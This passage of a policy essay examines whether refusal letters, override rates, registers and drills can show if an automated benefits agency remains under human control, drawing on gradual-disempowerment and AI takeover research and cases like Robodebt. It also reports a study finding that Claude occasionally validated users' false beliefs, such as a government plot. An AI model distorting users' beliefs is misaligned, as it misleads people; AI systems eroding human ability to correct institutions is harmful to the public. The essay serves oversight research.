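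Suppliers must also report serious incidents, usually within 15 days of learning about them. These include deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. But a gradual change, such as a cut-off that falls by one point each quarter, may never produce an event that anyone recognises as an incident.

### The duties compared

| Duty | Unit reported | Denominator? | Change over time | Links between systems | Human intervention | Who has access |
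|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adverse-action notice** | One refusal | No | No | No | No | The applicant |
| **HMDA** | One mortgage application | Yes, for lenders that must report | Yearly | Names the underwriting software, but doesn't link a person's applications | Software's recommendation and final decision, but only in the confidential data | Public, with some details withheld; regulators see more |
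| **DSA database** | One restriction | No, because it omits content left alone | Almost daily, but reporting practices also change | No | Says whether a decision was automated, often unreliably | Public |
| **Local Law 144** | One hiring tool | Yes, by group | Yearly | No, though some audits combine several employers' data | No | Public, if the employer publishes |
| **Government registers** | One tool or use | Rarely | Usually only updated descriptions | Sometimes names a shared supplier | Describes the role of staff, rarely how often they override the tool | Public, with exemptions |
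| **AI Act** | One system, assessment or incident | Not in the public entry | Through suppliers' monitoring | Through suppliers' monitoring, where relevant | Describes planned supervision | Basic entries and summaries for the public, the rest for regulators |

If the benefits agency had to publish records like HMDA's, anyone could calculate its 12 per cent refusal rate and see that one region's rate was 20 per cent. They could also see refusals rise after managers lowered the cut-off in March. But if the public file left out exact dates, as HMDA's does, the first year's figures would combine about two months of decisions under the old cut-off with ten under the new one. Annual refusals would appear to rise from 80,000 to about 113,000 instead of 120,000, and the records would not show that managers had caused the increase.

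## Could case-by-case reasons reveal a gradual loss of human control?

Records with exact dates would show when the benefits agency lowered its cut-off, but not whether anyone could still raise it. Managers might order an increase and find that nobody left on the staff understands the formula and that the contractor can't change it without breaking something else.

If such obstacles built up over many small steps, people's practical ability to decide, change or stop what automated institutions do would decline. This structural loss of human control could happen without anyone intending it, even if every refusal letter were accurate.

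### Why a state might stop needing its people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this could happen to a whole society without any AI system trying to seize power. The paper argues that governments and economies now serve people fairly well for two reasons. People control them explicitly, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human work and cooperation, so they harm themselves if they neglect people too badly. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

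A government needs workers to tax, soldiers to defend it and officials to run its offices. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that these needs helped make states more responsive. A state that wants skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Officials also use their own judgement when they apply rules, and police officers can refuse an order. Rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and can ignore more of what citizens want.

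AI could weaken all these ties. If AI did most of the work, governments would get most of their tax revenue from AI profits, and automated police and administrators would not refuse orders. Services might improve at the same time. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a state with less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient offices, where elections continue but politicians rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. In their worst case, people lose even basic freedoms and might not survive.

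Testing each system separately wouldn't rule out a gradual loss of human control. Kulveit and colleagues think society could drift away from human interests even while each AI system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals".

The benefits agency could drift in this way with three ordinary systems. One scores claims by their risk of being false. Another recommends the cut-off that will keep spending within the budget. A third sorts complaints and writes a weekly summary for managers, who have set it to leave out cases that staff have closed. The scores are accurate, spending stays within the budget and the summaries are short. Meanwhile, the cut-off keeps falling until it reaches 62, although nobody decided that the agency should support far fewer people.

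*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) makes a similar prediction about ministers, who would keep their formal authority while effective control moved to the systems that draft documents and filter what reaches them. It uses Robodebt as its example, arguing that the automated system insulated the cabinet from the suffering the policy caused. But officials did much of this themselves by misleading the cabinet and avoiding appeals. Automation's clearest effect was to let the department pursue far more people.

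### What it means to be in control

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be foregone conclusions, so someone who wants the sun to rise tomorrow doesn't control the sun just because it rises.

They list four requirements, which would apply to the benefits agency as follows:

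- **Setting and changing goals.** Managers must be able to choose a new aim later, even if they have paid a great deal for a system that pursues the old one.
- **A working control loop.** They must find out what the system is doing, decide on a response and see it take effect.
- **Enough capacity.** An agency that has dismissed its caseworkers may run smoothly until a flood destroys thousands of applicants' payslips.
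- **Compatible goals.** A contractor that earns a fee for each false claim it finds has a reason to resist a higher cut-off.

Chin and colleagues add that one must always ask who has control and at what level. A minister who can change a formula overnight has more control than one who must persuade a thousand caseworkers. The public may have less control under the formula, because the caseworkers might have objected or told a journalist. Losing control at one level also doesn't necessarily mean losing it at a higher one. An agency might be unable to correct a single rule while parliament could still close the whole programme.

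On this definition, people can lose control because of systems far less capable than the superintelligent machines that most discussion of the subject is about. They can also lose control without any machine gaining it, for example when a system stops working and nobody can replace it.

### Two agencies with identical letters

Two hypothetical benefits agencies, North and South, use the same formula and the same cut-off of 62. In North, the minister can order a different cut-off and it will take effect within a week. Staff understand the formula, and caseworkers can take over if it fails. In South, the staff who understood the formula have left, and an order to change it would not affect who gets paid. For now, both ministers are happy with 62.

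If Ana applied to both agencies, she would get the same letter from each. So would every other applicant, and a charity that collected all the letters would end up with two identical piles. The argument against relying on case-by-case reasons is therefore:

1. An individual explanation describes how the facts of a case led to an outcome under the rule in force.
2. Control depends on what would happen if somebody tried to change or withdraw that rule.
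3. Two agencies can apply the same rule to the same cases and still differ in what would happen.
4. While nobody tries to change the rule, accurate explanations from the two agencies can be identical.
5. So explanations of this kind can't show whether an agency is under control, however many of them people collect.

Probability gives a more exact version of the last step. Someone who is unsure whether an agency is under control should update their odds like this:

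odds after reading the letters = odds before × P(letters if under control) ÷ P(letters if not)

The two probabilities are the same for North and South, so the ratio is 1 and even a million letters don't change the odds. Pooling letters can reveal more about the rule, but here the rule is already known.

South's minister may not realise that she has lost control, because she is getting what she wants, and she will find out only when she wants something else. In Chin and colleagues' terms, her goal has become a foregone conclusion.

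If a system outside human control began to behave strangely, the letters might show that its rule had changed. But North's rule also changes whenever its minister revises it, and two letters with different cut-offs don't show whether somebody chose the new one or whether that person could reverse it. A rule that never changes is equally ambiguous, since people may be content with it or unable to alter it.

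The argument applies equally to two offices full of clerks, so it can't by itself show that automation is dangerous. But with clerks, people have other reasons to think that a rule can change. A manager can give the clerks new instructions, and the clerks can warn that a rule is causing harm. Kulveit and colleagues worry that automation removes these assurances, and the letters can't replace them. The assurances were never perfect; Dutch officials, for example, enforced the all-or-nothing repayment rule for years.

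Its weakest point is the first step, because an agency could put more in its letters than the facts and the rule.

### Naming the person behind the rule

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, separates two things outsiders need to know about a government decision: the reasons for it and which official or institution is responsible. Ana's letter gives the reasons. It could also state that a named deputy director set the cut-off on 1 March and last reviewed it in June, and that a caseworker read her file and left the result unchanged.

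This would tell Ana whose decision to question and let the charity see whether a person had approved each change to the cut-off. If nobody had reviewed the rule for five years, every letter would show it. The letters from North and South might also no longer be identical, because South might have no deputy director to name.

But South could appoint someone who signed whatever the contractor proposed. Her name and the review date would be accurate, and the letters would match again. Caputo treats understanding and attribution as preconditions for accountability, which also requires that somebody can review the decision, contest it or impose a penalty.

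Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, objects that records of where a decision came from are useless to an institution that can no longer act on them. In Sahoo's simulation of a future with far more capable AI, human capacity is irreversibly lost after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years with measures to help people contest decisions. These figures depend on one researcher's assumptions and are poor evidence of actual timing. The objection does not depend on them, because an institution can know who set a cut-off and still have no one able to change it.

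Caputo's proposal would make the extra lines in the letter more meaningful. The agency would have to go through a formal process before using any model update large enough to amount to changing the rule the model applies. It would also keep a dossier on each system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. As long as the agency recognised which updates were large enough, retraining a model could not tighten the rules without anyone deciding to do so. Ana's letter could then refer to an actual decision to change the rule, although most of the useful information would be in the dossier.

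### When the law changed and the software didn't

An agency's decisions can provide better evidence if somebody with authority has tried to change them. In Australia, parliament did this by accident.

Many unemployed Australians must apply for jobs and attend appointments to keep their benefits. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how the government treated people who repeatedly failed to do this. An official at Services Australia, which pays the benefits, decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If not, the law said the government "must" reduce or cancel the payment. In April 2022 parliament changed "must" to "may", so that officials could spare someone who had, for example, missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

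The software stayed the same. When an official recorded a failure without a reasonable excuse, it cancelled the payment automatically, and officials didn't consider whether cancellation was appropriate. This continued until July 2024 and affected 964 people. Quality checks at Services Australia and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which was responsible for the policy, missed the mistake.

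A line in each letter confirming that a human had taken part would have been true, because an official had judged the person's excuse. But no human considered the part that parliament had added. The software also did what its designers had specified, so the case fits Kulveit and colleagues' description on a small scale, although it involved ordinary automation rather than advanced AI.

Someone could have noticed the problem by comparing decisions from before and after April 2022, but they would have needed a list of everyone whom officials had found to have no excuse, including anyone who kept their payment. If officials should have used their new discretion to spare one person in a hundred, the chance that they would spare none of 964 people is 0.99 to the power of 964, or about 1 in 16,000. Cancellation letters alone would have left out the people who kept their payment, the same gap as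 in the charity's refusal letters.

The aftermath shows that control can be partial. On 4 July 2024 DEWR's head ordered a pause in these cancellations. Another 45 people then lost payments automatically under a separate provision, which officials did not pause until 24 September. In June 2025 a review by the consultancy Deloitte found that the computer system had become increasingly unstable and that repeated changes had caused unexpected harm. DEWR restarted two of the paused parts of the scheme on 26 October 2026 and expects to restart the rest in early 2027. Officials could stop most of the cancellations by order, but they needed more than two years to restart parts of the scheme in a way they considered lawful. An agency that could only switch off its payment system would be in a much worse position, because its claimants would get nothing.

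Automation doesn't explain everything that went wrong, since human officials can also fail to do what parliament tells them. The same 2022 law required the Secretary to issue safeguards for job seekers who used digital services. The Secretary postponed them to wait for wider government work on automated decisions, and in September 2026 DEWR was still consulting the public on a draft.

For North and South, a new law would finally make the letters informative. Without one, even a million letters would not help someone judge whether an agency is under control. Suppose an agency under control puts a new law into effect on time in 90 per cent of cases, while one that is out of control does so in only 20 per cent, when the change happens to suit its software. Someone who began with even odds should then be about 82 per cent confident that an agency is under control if it makes the change on time,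 and 11 per cent confident if it doesn't.

This evidence is limited, however. An agency might respond to a small change in its cut-off but be unable to abandon the model altogether. The evidence also depends on the law changing in a way that affects people's results, which may not happen for years, although the government could test its control deliberately. And the letters are useful only to someone who knows what parliament ordered and when.

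### Who would still know how to decide?

A duty to give reasons might protect human control even if nobody learned anything from the reasons. To explain why Ana's claim failed, a caseworker has to understand the formula, read her file and notice if the formula doesn't fit her case. If the agency later needed to replace the model, it would have people who knew how to decide claims.

Chin and colleagues cite evidence that people can lose such skills. In one set of trials, participants solved fraction problems with an AI assistant, which the researchers then removed without warning. They solved 57 per cent of the test problems, while people who had never had the assistant solved 73 per cent. Another study found that doctors who continuously used AI to look for growths in the bowel detected fewer of them. Companies can also lose skills when they lose staff. The payments company Klarna reduced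 its workforce after giving much of its customer service to AI, then admitted it had gone too far and began hiring again. Klarna could still find people to hire, but this may be harder for an agency whose rules nobody else uses.

But the law would have to require people to work out the reasons themselves. Language models can write refusal letters, and a caseworker who approves 200 of them a day gets little practice at judging claims. If the benefits agency required caseworkers to write the decisions themselves in 1 per cent of its 120,000 refusals, and each took three hours, the work would take 3,600 hours a year, enough to keep about two full-time caseworkers in practice. Two experts could help to check or rebuild the formula, but they couldn't take over the processing of a million applications.

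This reply therefore restores some control but doesn't make the loss of control any easier to see. Ana couldn't tell from a well-written letter whether an experienced caseworker or a language model had written it.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026) disputes Kulveit and colleagues' thesis in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that in their scenario technology drives events while society stays passive. They describe feedback that strengthens the trend, such as companies using AI profits to influence governments, but pay little attention to feedback that would slow it. People who lose jobs or freedoms may organise against the systems responsible. Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the American screenwriters who demanded limits on AI in 2023. The European Union, China and the United States also have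 different laws and institutions, so a single smooth decline worldwide seems unlikely.

This is a fair criticism of how confidently the scenario moves from one step to the next, but a weaker reason to expect a good outcome. Kulveit and colleagues consider protest, but they think automated surveillance and policing could defeat it. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that people could still lose control permanently. Jedlička also accepts that events might follow the gradual path for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted them.

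The identical-letters argument also leaves out how individual reasons can help people resist. People who understand why they lost something can demand that the government change the rule, and its response shows whether it still can. When an algorithm set A-level grades in England, the grades themselves didn't reveal whether ministers could withdraw it. Ministers showed that they could when pupils' anger led them to do so.

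A more direct objection to the thesis is that elections, courts and budgets still constrain automated agencies. The Dutch cabinet resigned over childcare benefits, and a Federal Court case ended Robodebt's income averaging. In the United States, a federal court struck down the funding plan for the stock market's expensive audit trail. The US Supreme Court has also been reducing the independence of agencies. In 2024 it stopped deferring to their interpretations of the law, and in June 2026 it overruled the precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from being fired by the president. Caputo sees these rulings as attempts to move power to institutions that the public can understand and hold responsible, though with a loss of expertise.

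These examples are good evidence that people outside an agency can still overrule it, but Robodebt showed that they are weaker evidence of how quickly people can do so. The power to dismiss an agency's head also doesn't guarantee that the successor can change the agency's software.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) calls it "simply delusional" to expect today's democratic institutions to restrain the power of technology companies and autonomous AI. It argues that free elections have always coexisted with great inequalities of wealth and influence. That is true, but it doesn't follow that voters can't control a benefits agency, which depends on parliament for its money and legal powers.

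Kulveit and colleagues could accept all these successes. They claim that such checks work partly because governments still need people, so evidence from today's governments can't settle what would happen if that need disappeared. Rentier states offer only limited support for this claim. Norway remained a democracy after it discovered oil, perhaps because its democratic institutions were already strong. Benefit claimants may be a closer comparison, since governments depend relatively little on their taxes. Robodebt's victims waited far longer for relief than the A-level pupils did, which fits the theory but has simpler explanations, such as the political influence of the pupils' families.

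Caputo is more hopeful that AI could help people oversee agencies. Courts, legislators and members of the public could use it to search huge records, translate technical material and find the assumptions a decision depends on. If this worked, an automated agency could be easier to control than a large office of human experts. Kulveit and colleagues worry that overseers would then rely on systems they couldn't check either. The risk is greater if the overseers' model makes the same mistakes as the agency's, and Kim and colleagues found that language models often share mistakes.

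Much may depend on whether governments keep enough people who can question the tools' output. Caputo reports that US agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact", while the government was cutting its expert workforce.

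## How could human control over an automated administration be measured?

An inventory that lists 3,611 uses of AI doesn't show whether officials could still change or stop any of them. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure this control, but most measure how much an institution relies on automation, because that is much easier to find out than whether people could change what the institution does.

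### The share of decisions that people make

The simplest measure is the share of decisions in which a person plays a real part. Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, calculates it like this:

human share = 1 − (automation-only decisions ÷ all decisions)

Suppose the benefits agency decides 700,000 of its million applications a year without a caseworker looking at them. Its human share is 1 − 0.7, or 0.3. Basir proposes that institutions track this figure and respond if it falls below a set limit, for example by adding human review or restoring an earlier version of the system. Basir's examples use an illustrative limit of 0.8.

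To measure human control, an agency would need a log of who did what in every case and a definition of what it means for a person to play a real part in a decision. Basir counts decisions as automation-only if they happen "without meaningful human review, override opportunity, or contestability", which leaves unclear whether a decision must lack all three or only one. If it must lack all three, an agency with an appeals office could score a perfect 1 even if no caseworker ever opened a file. If lacking one is enough, the agency has to show that its reviews were meaningful, which it can't do with a log of clicks.

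The measure also treats all decisions as equally important. The 700,000 might be approvals of low-scoring claims, which few applicants would object to. If the agency gave those back to caseworkers and automated all 120,000 refusals instead, its share would rise to 0.88 and pass Basir's limit, even though a human would no longer look at the claims of the people with the most to lose. Having software choose the cut-off every quarter would add only four automated decisions to a million.

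### Political indicators

Kulveit and colleagues, who fear that institutions will gradually stop needing people, suggest broader political indicators, including the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. Complexity is easy to measure from published laws, but it can have other causes, as tax law did long before AI. A one-line law allowing an agency to use any software it chooses would also count as simple, even if the software contained thousands of rules.

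They also suggest tracking the role of AI in making policy, in legal proceedings and in the security forces. Existing registers of government systems are incomplete and rarely show how much influence a system has. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) propose looking for signs of drift in procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings, which they rate as easy to obtain but only moderately useful. The benefits agency's budget might show that it spends more each year on software and less on caseworkers, but not whether the remaining caseworkers control the software.

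The indicator closest to control is how well traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. Researchers could measure this by comparing what parliament ordered with what agencies did, and when. Australia's 2022 change from "must" to "may" would score badly because the automatic cancellations continued for 27 months. The comparison can mislead if most new laws require what the software already does, because an agency that nobody could redirect would then appear obedient.

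### Who can settle a decision?

In the RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) examine which groups can settle a decision, using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a joint choice. A coalition is decisive if it gets its way whenever its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

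Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also describe three ways people can lose influence. Humans may drop out of decision-making roles (disenfranchisement), AI systems may gain decision-making power (AI enfranchisement), or AI systems may shape which options humans get to consider (agenda control).

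Suppose a committee of five officials sets the benefits agency's cut-off by majority vote. Any three of them can adopt a new cut-off, and there are ten ways to choose three people from five. The table shows how the minimal coalitions change if the committee changes.

| Change to the committee | Minimal coalitions able to adopt a new cut-off | Size of each | How many contain no AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
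| None | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Two officials leave and nobody replaces them | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| AI systems take over two of the five seats | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Five officials vote, but only on cut-offs that an AI system has put forward | 10 | 4, including the system | 0 |

In the third row, the officials can still win a vote without the AI systems, but only if all three agree. If the two AI systems are copies of the same model and always vote alike, they need only one official's vote. With one more seat, AI systems could adopt a cut-off without any official's vote.

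An analyst who counted only the people who vote would miss the system's part in the fourth row, and the committee would look the same as in the first. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms because people never learn about the options that the AI excluded. Detecting it would require a record of the cut-offs that the system considered and left out.

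In Moon and Boudreaux's model, the erosion ends when a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This is also true under a human dictator, so counting coalitions is of little use without also identifying their members.

Moon and Boudreaux advise governments to track who belongs to decisive coalitions over many years, because each change may not look alarming on its own. They also suggest setting minimum levels of human participation in fields such as the military and critical infrastructure, and regularly assessing whether an organisation could return decisions to people.

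The model is hardest to apply where nobody votes. Under a benefits agency's rules, a caseworker who may reverse the software's decisions is decisive on her own. But if she approves 200 refusals a day without reading them, the software makes the decisions. The rules are the same whether or not she reads the cases, so an analyst needs evidence of what she does. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system handles.

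### When the override rate falls

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, argues that many proposed measures don't separate uses of AI that give people more power from uses that take it away. For example, if everyone used AI to write all their code, programmers might have lost control of their work, or they might be getting much more of what they want. The post suggests adding evidence such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job.

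Override rates have the same problem. Suppose the agency's model recommends 100,000 refusals a year and caseworkers reverse 8 per cent of them. A few years later, they reverse only 1 per cent. Either of two histories could explain the fall, assuming for simplicity that caseworkers never reverse a correct recommendation:

| | Before | After: a better model | After: rubber-stamping |
|---|---|---|---|
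| **Wrong recommendations** | 10,000 | 1,250 | 10,000 |
| **Share that caseworkers catch** | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| **Override rate** | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| **People wrongly refused** | 2,000 | 250 | 9,000 |

No one could tell from the override rate alone whether the number of people wrongly refused had fallen by seven-eighths or more than quadrupled.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests testing reviewers by sending them examples that they ought to flag. An agency could slip 200 wrong recommendations into its caseworkers' normal workload without telling them which ones. Caseworkers who were still checking properly would catch about 160 (80%), and caseworkers who were rubber-stamping would catch about 20 (10%). That difference is too large to be due to chance, since the margins of error are about 6 percentage points either way for the careful caseworkers and 4 for the others.

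The agency would need more planted errors to notice a slow decline. It would need about 290 a year to reliably detect a fall from 80 to 70 per cent in the share caught, by the formula the welfare charity used for refusal rates. The agency would also have to include recommendations it knew were correct, because a caseworker who reversed everything would catch every planted error. The test claims should be invented, so that no real applicant loses money if a caseworker misses an error.

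*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgment in science, calls for introducing one known error into verified material and comparing a neutral condition with one that asks for an audit. An agency could make the same comparison with its caseworkers. If they caught 20 errors in their normal work but 160 when asked to look for mistakes, they would still have the skill but probably lack the time or the motive. If they caught 20 both times, more time alone would be unlikely to help.

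Planted errors have limits, though. A commenter on the post points out that they will tend to be mistakes somebody expected and could easily specify. The commenter adds that institutions have their own reasons, such as fear of legal liability, for not responding to a mistake after a reviewer finds it. In Robodebt, for example, members of Australia's tribunal repeatedly caught the mistake in income averaging, and the department corrected one debt at a time.

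The benefits agency should therefore check what happens to a planted error after a caseworker flags it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human control but have little practical effect. It recommends checking whether reviewers could actually change outcomes, how good their overrides were, and how often they escalated problems. TechDispatch (2025), a data protection briefing, says people often wrongly assume that human operators have the authority to decide and suitable ways to override the system.

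### How officials respond to automated advice

Studies of real officials give little support to the idea that people simply obey algorithms. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Some supervisors' case records included a risk score and others did not. With the score, supervisors placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, but changed little for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial disparities had widened.

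*Better Together?* (2025) reports another randomised trial, in which hundreds of US social workers used a risk score in real time while responding to reports of child maltreatment. It concludes that human oversight of algorithms can make decisions more efficient and more equitable. Social workers may know things about a family that the algorithm doesn't, and may care about goals other than accurate prediction.

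Officials don't give every score the same attention. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examined transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but noticed extreme ones. An average override rate would mix cases in which they had considered the score with cases in which they had ignored it. The benefits agency should therefore plant errors at several points on its scale, including just above the cut-off, where a small mistake can change the result.

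A glitch caused a risk-scoring tool at a child maltreatment hotline to show call workers wrong scores, which accidentally created something close to a planted-error test. Chouldechova (2022) and co-authors found that workers' decisions had moved closer to the algorithm's assessments after the tool arrived, but that workers were less likely to follow it when the score was wrong. This is encouraging, although those workers could draw on other information about the family. A caseworker who sees only a score and three facts would be less likely to notice an error.

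In a more worrying experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. The professionals followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether it was fair or biased. By the usual measure, rejecting 45 per cent of a system's advice would count as vigorous supervision, even though they were no more likely to reject the biased advice. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the "fair" AI did reduce gender bias, so improving the recommendations achieved something that human review had not.

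Reviewers may be least useful when a system's recommendations are least accurate. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, cites a finding by Sele and Chugunova that human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. Explaining the system to reviewers may not solve this. An article in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

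Overrides can also make decisions worse. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes a trial in which judges followed the recommendations of a pretrial risk tool 70 per cent of the time. Their error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool. Stevenson and Doleac found that in sentencing, a defendant's race, age, job and marital status helped predict when judges would depart from the algorithm's advice, and that Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences. But another study in the review found that some judges outperform the algorithm. An agency that set a target for overrides could therefore encourage prejudice as well as good judgement.

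Reliance also varies with who the reviewers are. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US public with a sample from the military academy at West Point. Wrong advice from an AI system misled 9.0 per cent of the public and 3.9 per cent of the West Point group. Reluctance to use the AI's advice was roughly 45 per cent in both groups. The experiment covered only cases in which people followed incorrect advice, not those in which they overlooked something the AI hadn't mentioned. The benefits agency's caseworkers face this second problem whenever the model leaves an urgent detail out of a file.

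Experience with the job before automation may also affect how closely staff follow a model. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that newer workers at a child abuse hotline followed the risk score more closely than senior colleagues who had made such decisions before the tool existed. If the same were true at the benefits agency, its override rate would fall as older caseworkers retired, even if the model stayed the same and caseworkers remained as careful as before. The rate could also rise over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of Kentucky judges who at first adjusted their decisions to a risk tool, then drifted back to their old habits. The agency would need repeated tests, with separate results for staff hired before and after the model was introduced, to distinguish these changes from a loss of attention.

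### What 1.5 million conversations can show

Researchers can also look for lost control in what people say to AI systems. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, when they did the study. They looked for conversations that might lead people to believe false things, adopt value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Language models rated the conversations to protect users' privacy. In a check, more than 95 per cent of the models' ratings were within one step of human ratings on a four-step scale.

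Severe cases were rare. In the most common kind, Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, for example by telling a user that they were right about a government plot against them. These cases made up 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. Someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations would expect to find fewer than one. But Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them at the same rate.

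About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development. Sharma and colleagues also found signs that harm had already occurred, such as users acting on false beliefs or regretting messages that Claude had written for them. Such distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. These figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking advice may never return to say so.

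In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, the riskier ones received more approval than average. An agency that judged its software by how much caseworkers said they liked it could be misled in the same way.

Each rating in *Who's in Charge?* covers a single conversation and concerns one person's beliefs, values and actions at that moment. The ratings don't measure control over institutions, and Sharma and colleagues don't say they do. They distinguish what they rate from the more permanent and structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people have fewer ways to influence society at all. The minister of South, the hypothetical agency that no longer responds to orders, could use Claude every day without picking up a false belief and still be unable to raise the cut-off.

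Researchers could apply the same method to the conversations that an agency's caseworkers have with an AI assistant at work, counting how often caseworkers ask what to decide and how often they copy the answer unchanged. That would measure reliance across thousands of cases, but somebody would still have to test whether the agency could work in any other way.

### Could the agency do without the system?

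One way to measure whether people can take back control is to have them try. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the influence people have now from the chance that they will keep or regain it. The minister of North, the well-run agency, might be unable to change the cut-off during a two-week software upgrade, but she would expect to regain that power afterwards. South's minister might never regain it. A measure of present influence alone would give both ministers the same low score.

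Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover control from AI systems: the systems in charge would have to hand it back, people might no longer have the skills, and removing the systems from so many decisions could be too costly and complex. An agency could test whether these obstacles apply to it in at least three ways.

| Test | What to count | What it needs | How it could mislead |
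|---|---|---|---|
| **Decide claims without the model** | Claims decided in a week, and how many of the decisions are correct | Trained caseworkers and a second group to check their decisions | Managers may borrow experienced staff for a test they know about |
| **Move to another supplier** | The time and money needed before the new system works on a fixed set of old claims | The model, its documentation and a contract that allows the agency to share them | Both suppliers may depend on the same underlying model |
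| **Carry out a new policy by a deadline** | Days until the first correct decision, and the share of later decisions that follow the policy | The order and a record of every affected case, including approvals | The agency may choose a change that its software already allows |

The first test might reveal that an agency has too few caseworkers to decide applications by hand. A million applications a year is about 19,200 a week. If each takes half an hour, the agency needs roughly 270 caseworkers working 36 hours a week. If only two were still in practice, they would decide 144 a week. The agency might do better with a cruder fallback, such as paying everyone for a month and checking the claims later, but it would have to know that it could still make the payments.

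The caseworkers would also have to judge claims without using the formula. The agency's formula is so simple that they could add up the points on paper and reach the same results as the computer. This would show that the agency could keep working without the computer, but not that anyone there could decide claims without the formula.

Changing supplier would also test how much an agency depends on its current one. The new supplier could run 10,000 old applications through its version of the system and compare the results with the original decisions. A perfect match would show that the agency could move the system, but also that the new version had copied every old mistake. The agency would learn more by asking for one specified change, such as ignoring address changes, and checking that only the decisions that this change should affect came out differently.

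The policy test comes closest to measuring the difference between North and South, but its value depends heavily on the policy chosen. Raising the cut-off from 62 to 65 requires changing only one number, while removing address changes from the formula requires someone who understands it, and ending automated scoring requires people who can do the work instead. In the earlier example, one change made on time raised confidence that an agency was under control from 50 to 82 per cent. A second would raise it to 95 per cent, but only if the two tests were independent, and two small adjustments to the cut-off would hardly be independent.

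Drills cost money and can disrupt payments, so agencies have reasons to choose easy ones or postpone them. An outside auditor could choose the policy and the date, and run the drill on copies of old claims before trying it in one region. In South, even the easiest drill, an order to raise the cut-off by one point, would have shown the minister that the system no longer responded to her, and she would have learned this before she had any real need to change it.

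## How can individual complaints set off an inquiry into the whole system?

A drill can show that an agency can change its formula, but somebody still has to notice that the formula needs changing, and complaints are an obvious place to look. Suppose Ana proves that one of the two moves in her record belonged to another woman with the same name. The benefits agency could correct the record, pay her and close the file. It could also find out how the wrong address got there and whether other people have the same problem. When Australia's department lost Robodebt cases at the tribunal, it corrected only the individual debts.

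### Why appeals aren't enough

In *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw studied the disability benefits run by the US Social Security Administration (SSA). He argued that the fairness of a large benefits programme depends mainly on how managers train staff and check their work, and much less on appeals. People the SSA refuses can ask for a hearing before one of its own judges, then appeal to its Appeals Council, and finally go to a federal court.

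Gelbach and Marcus (2018) report in *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* that federal courts review only about 3 per cent of these judges' decisions. Claimants choose which decisions to appeal, and the SSA generally can't appeal when a judge awards benefits. One judge in Huntington, West Virginia, who later admitted taking illegal payments from a lawyer, awarded benefits worth $600 million over the recipients' lifetimes. His speed and approval rate should have alarmed managers, but they had a backlog to clear, so they sent his office 1,186 old cases from elsewhere.

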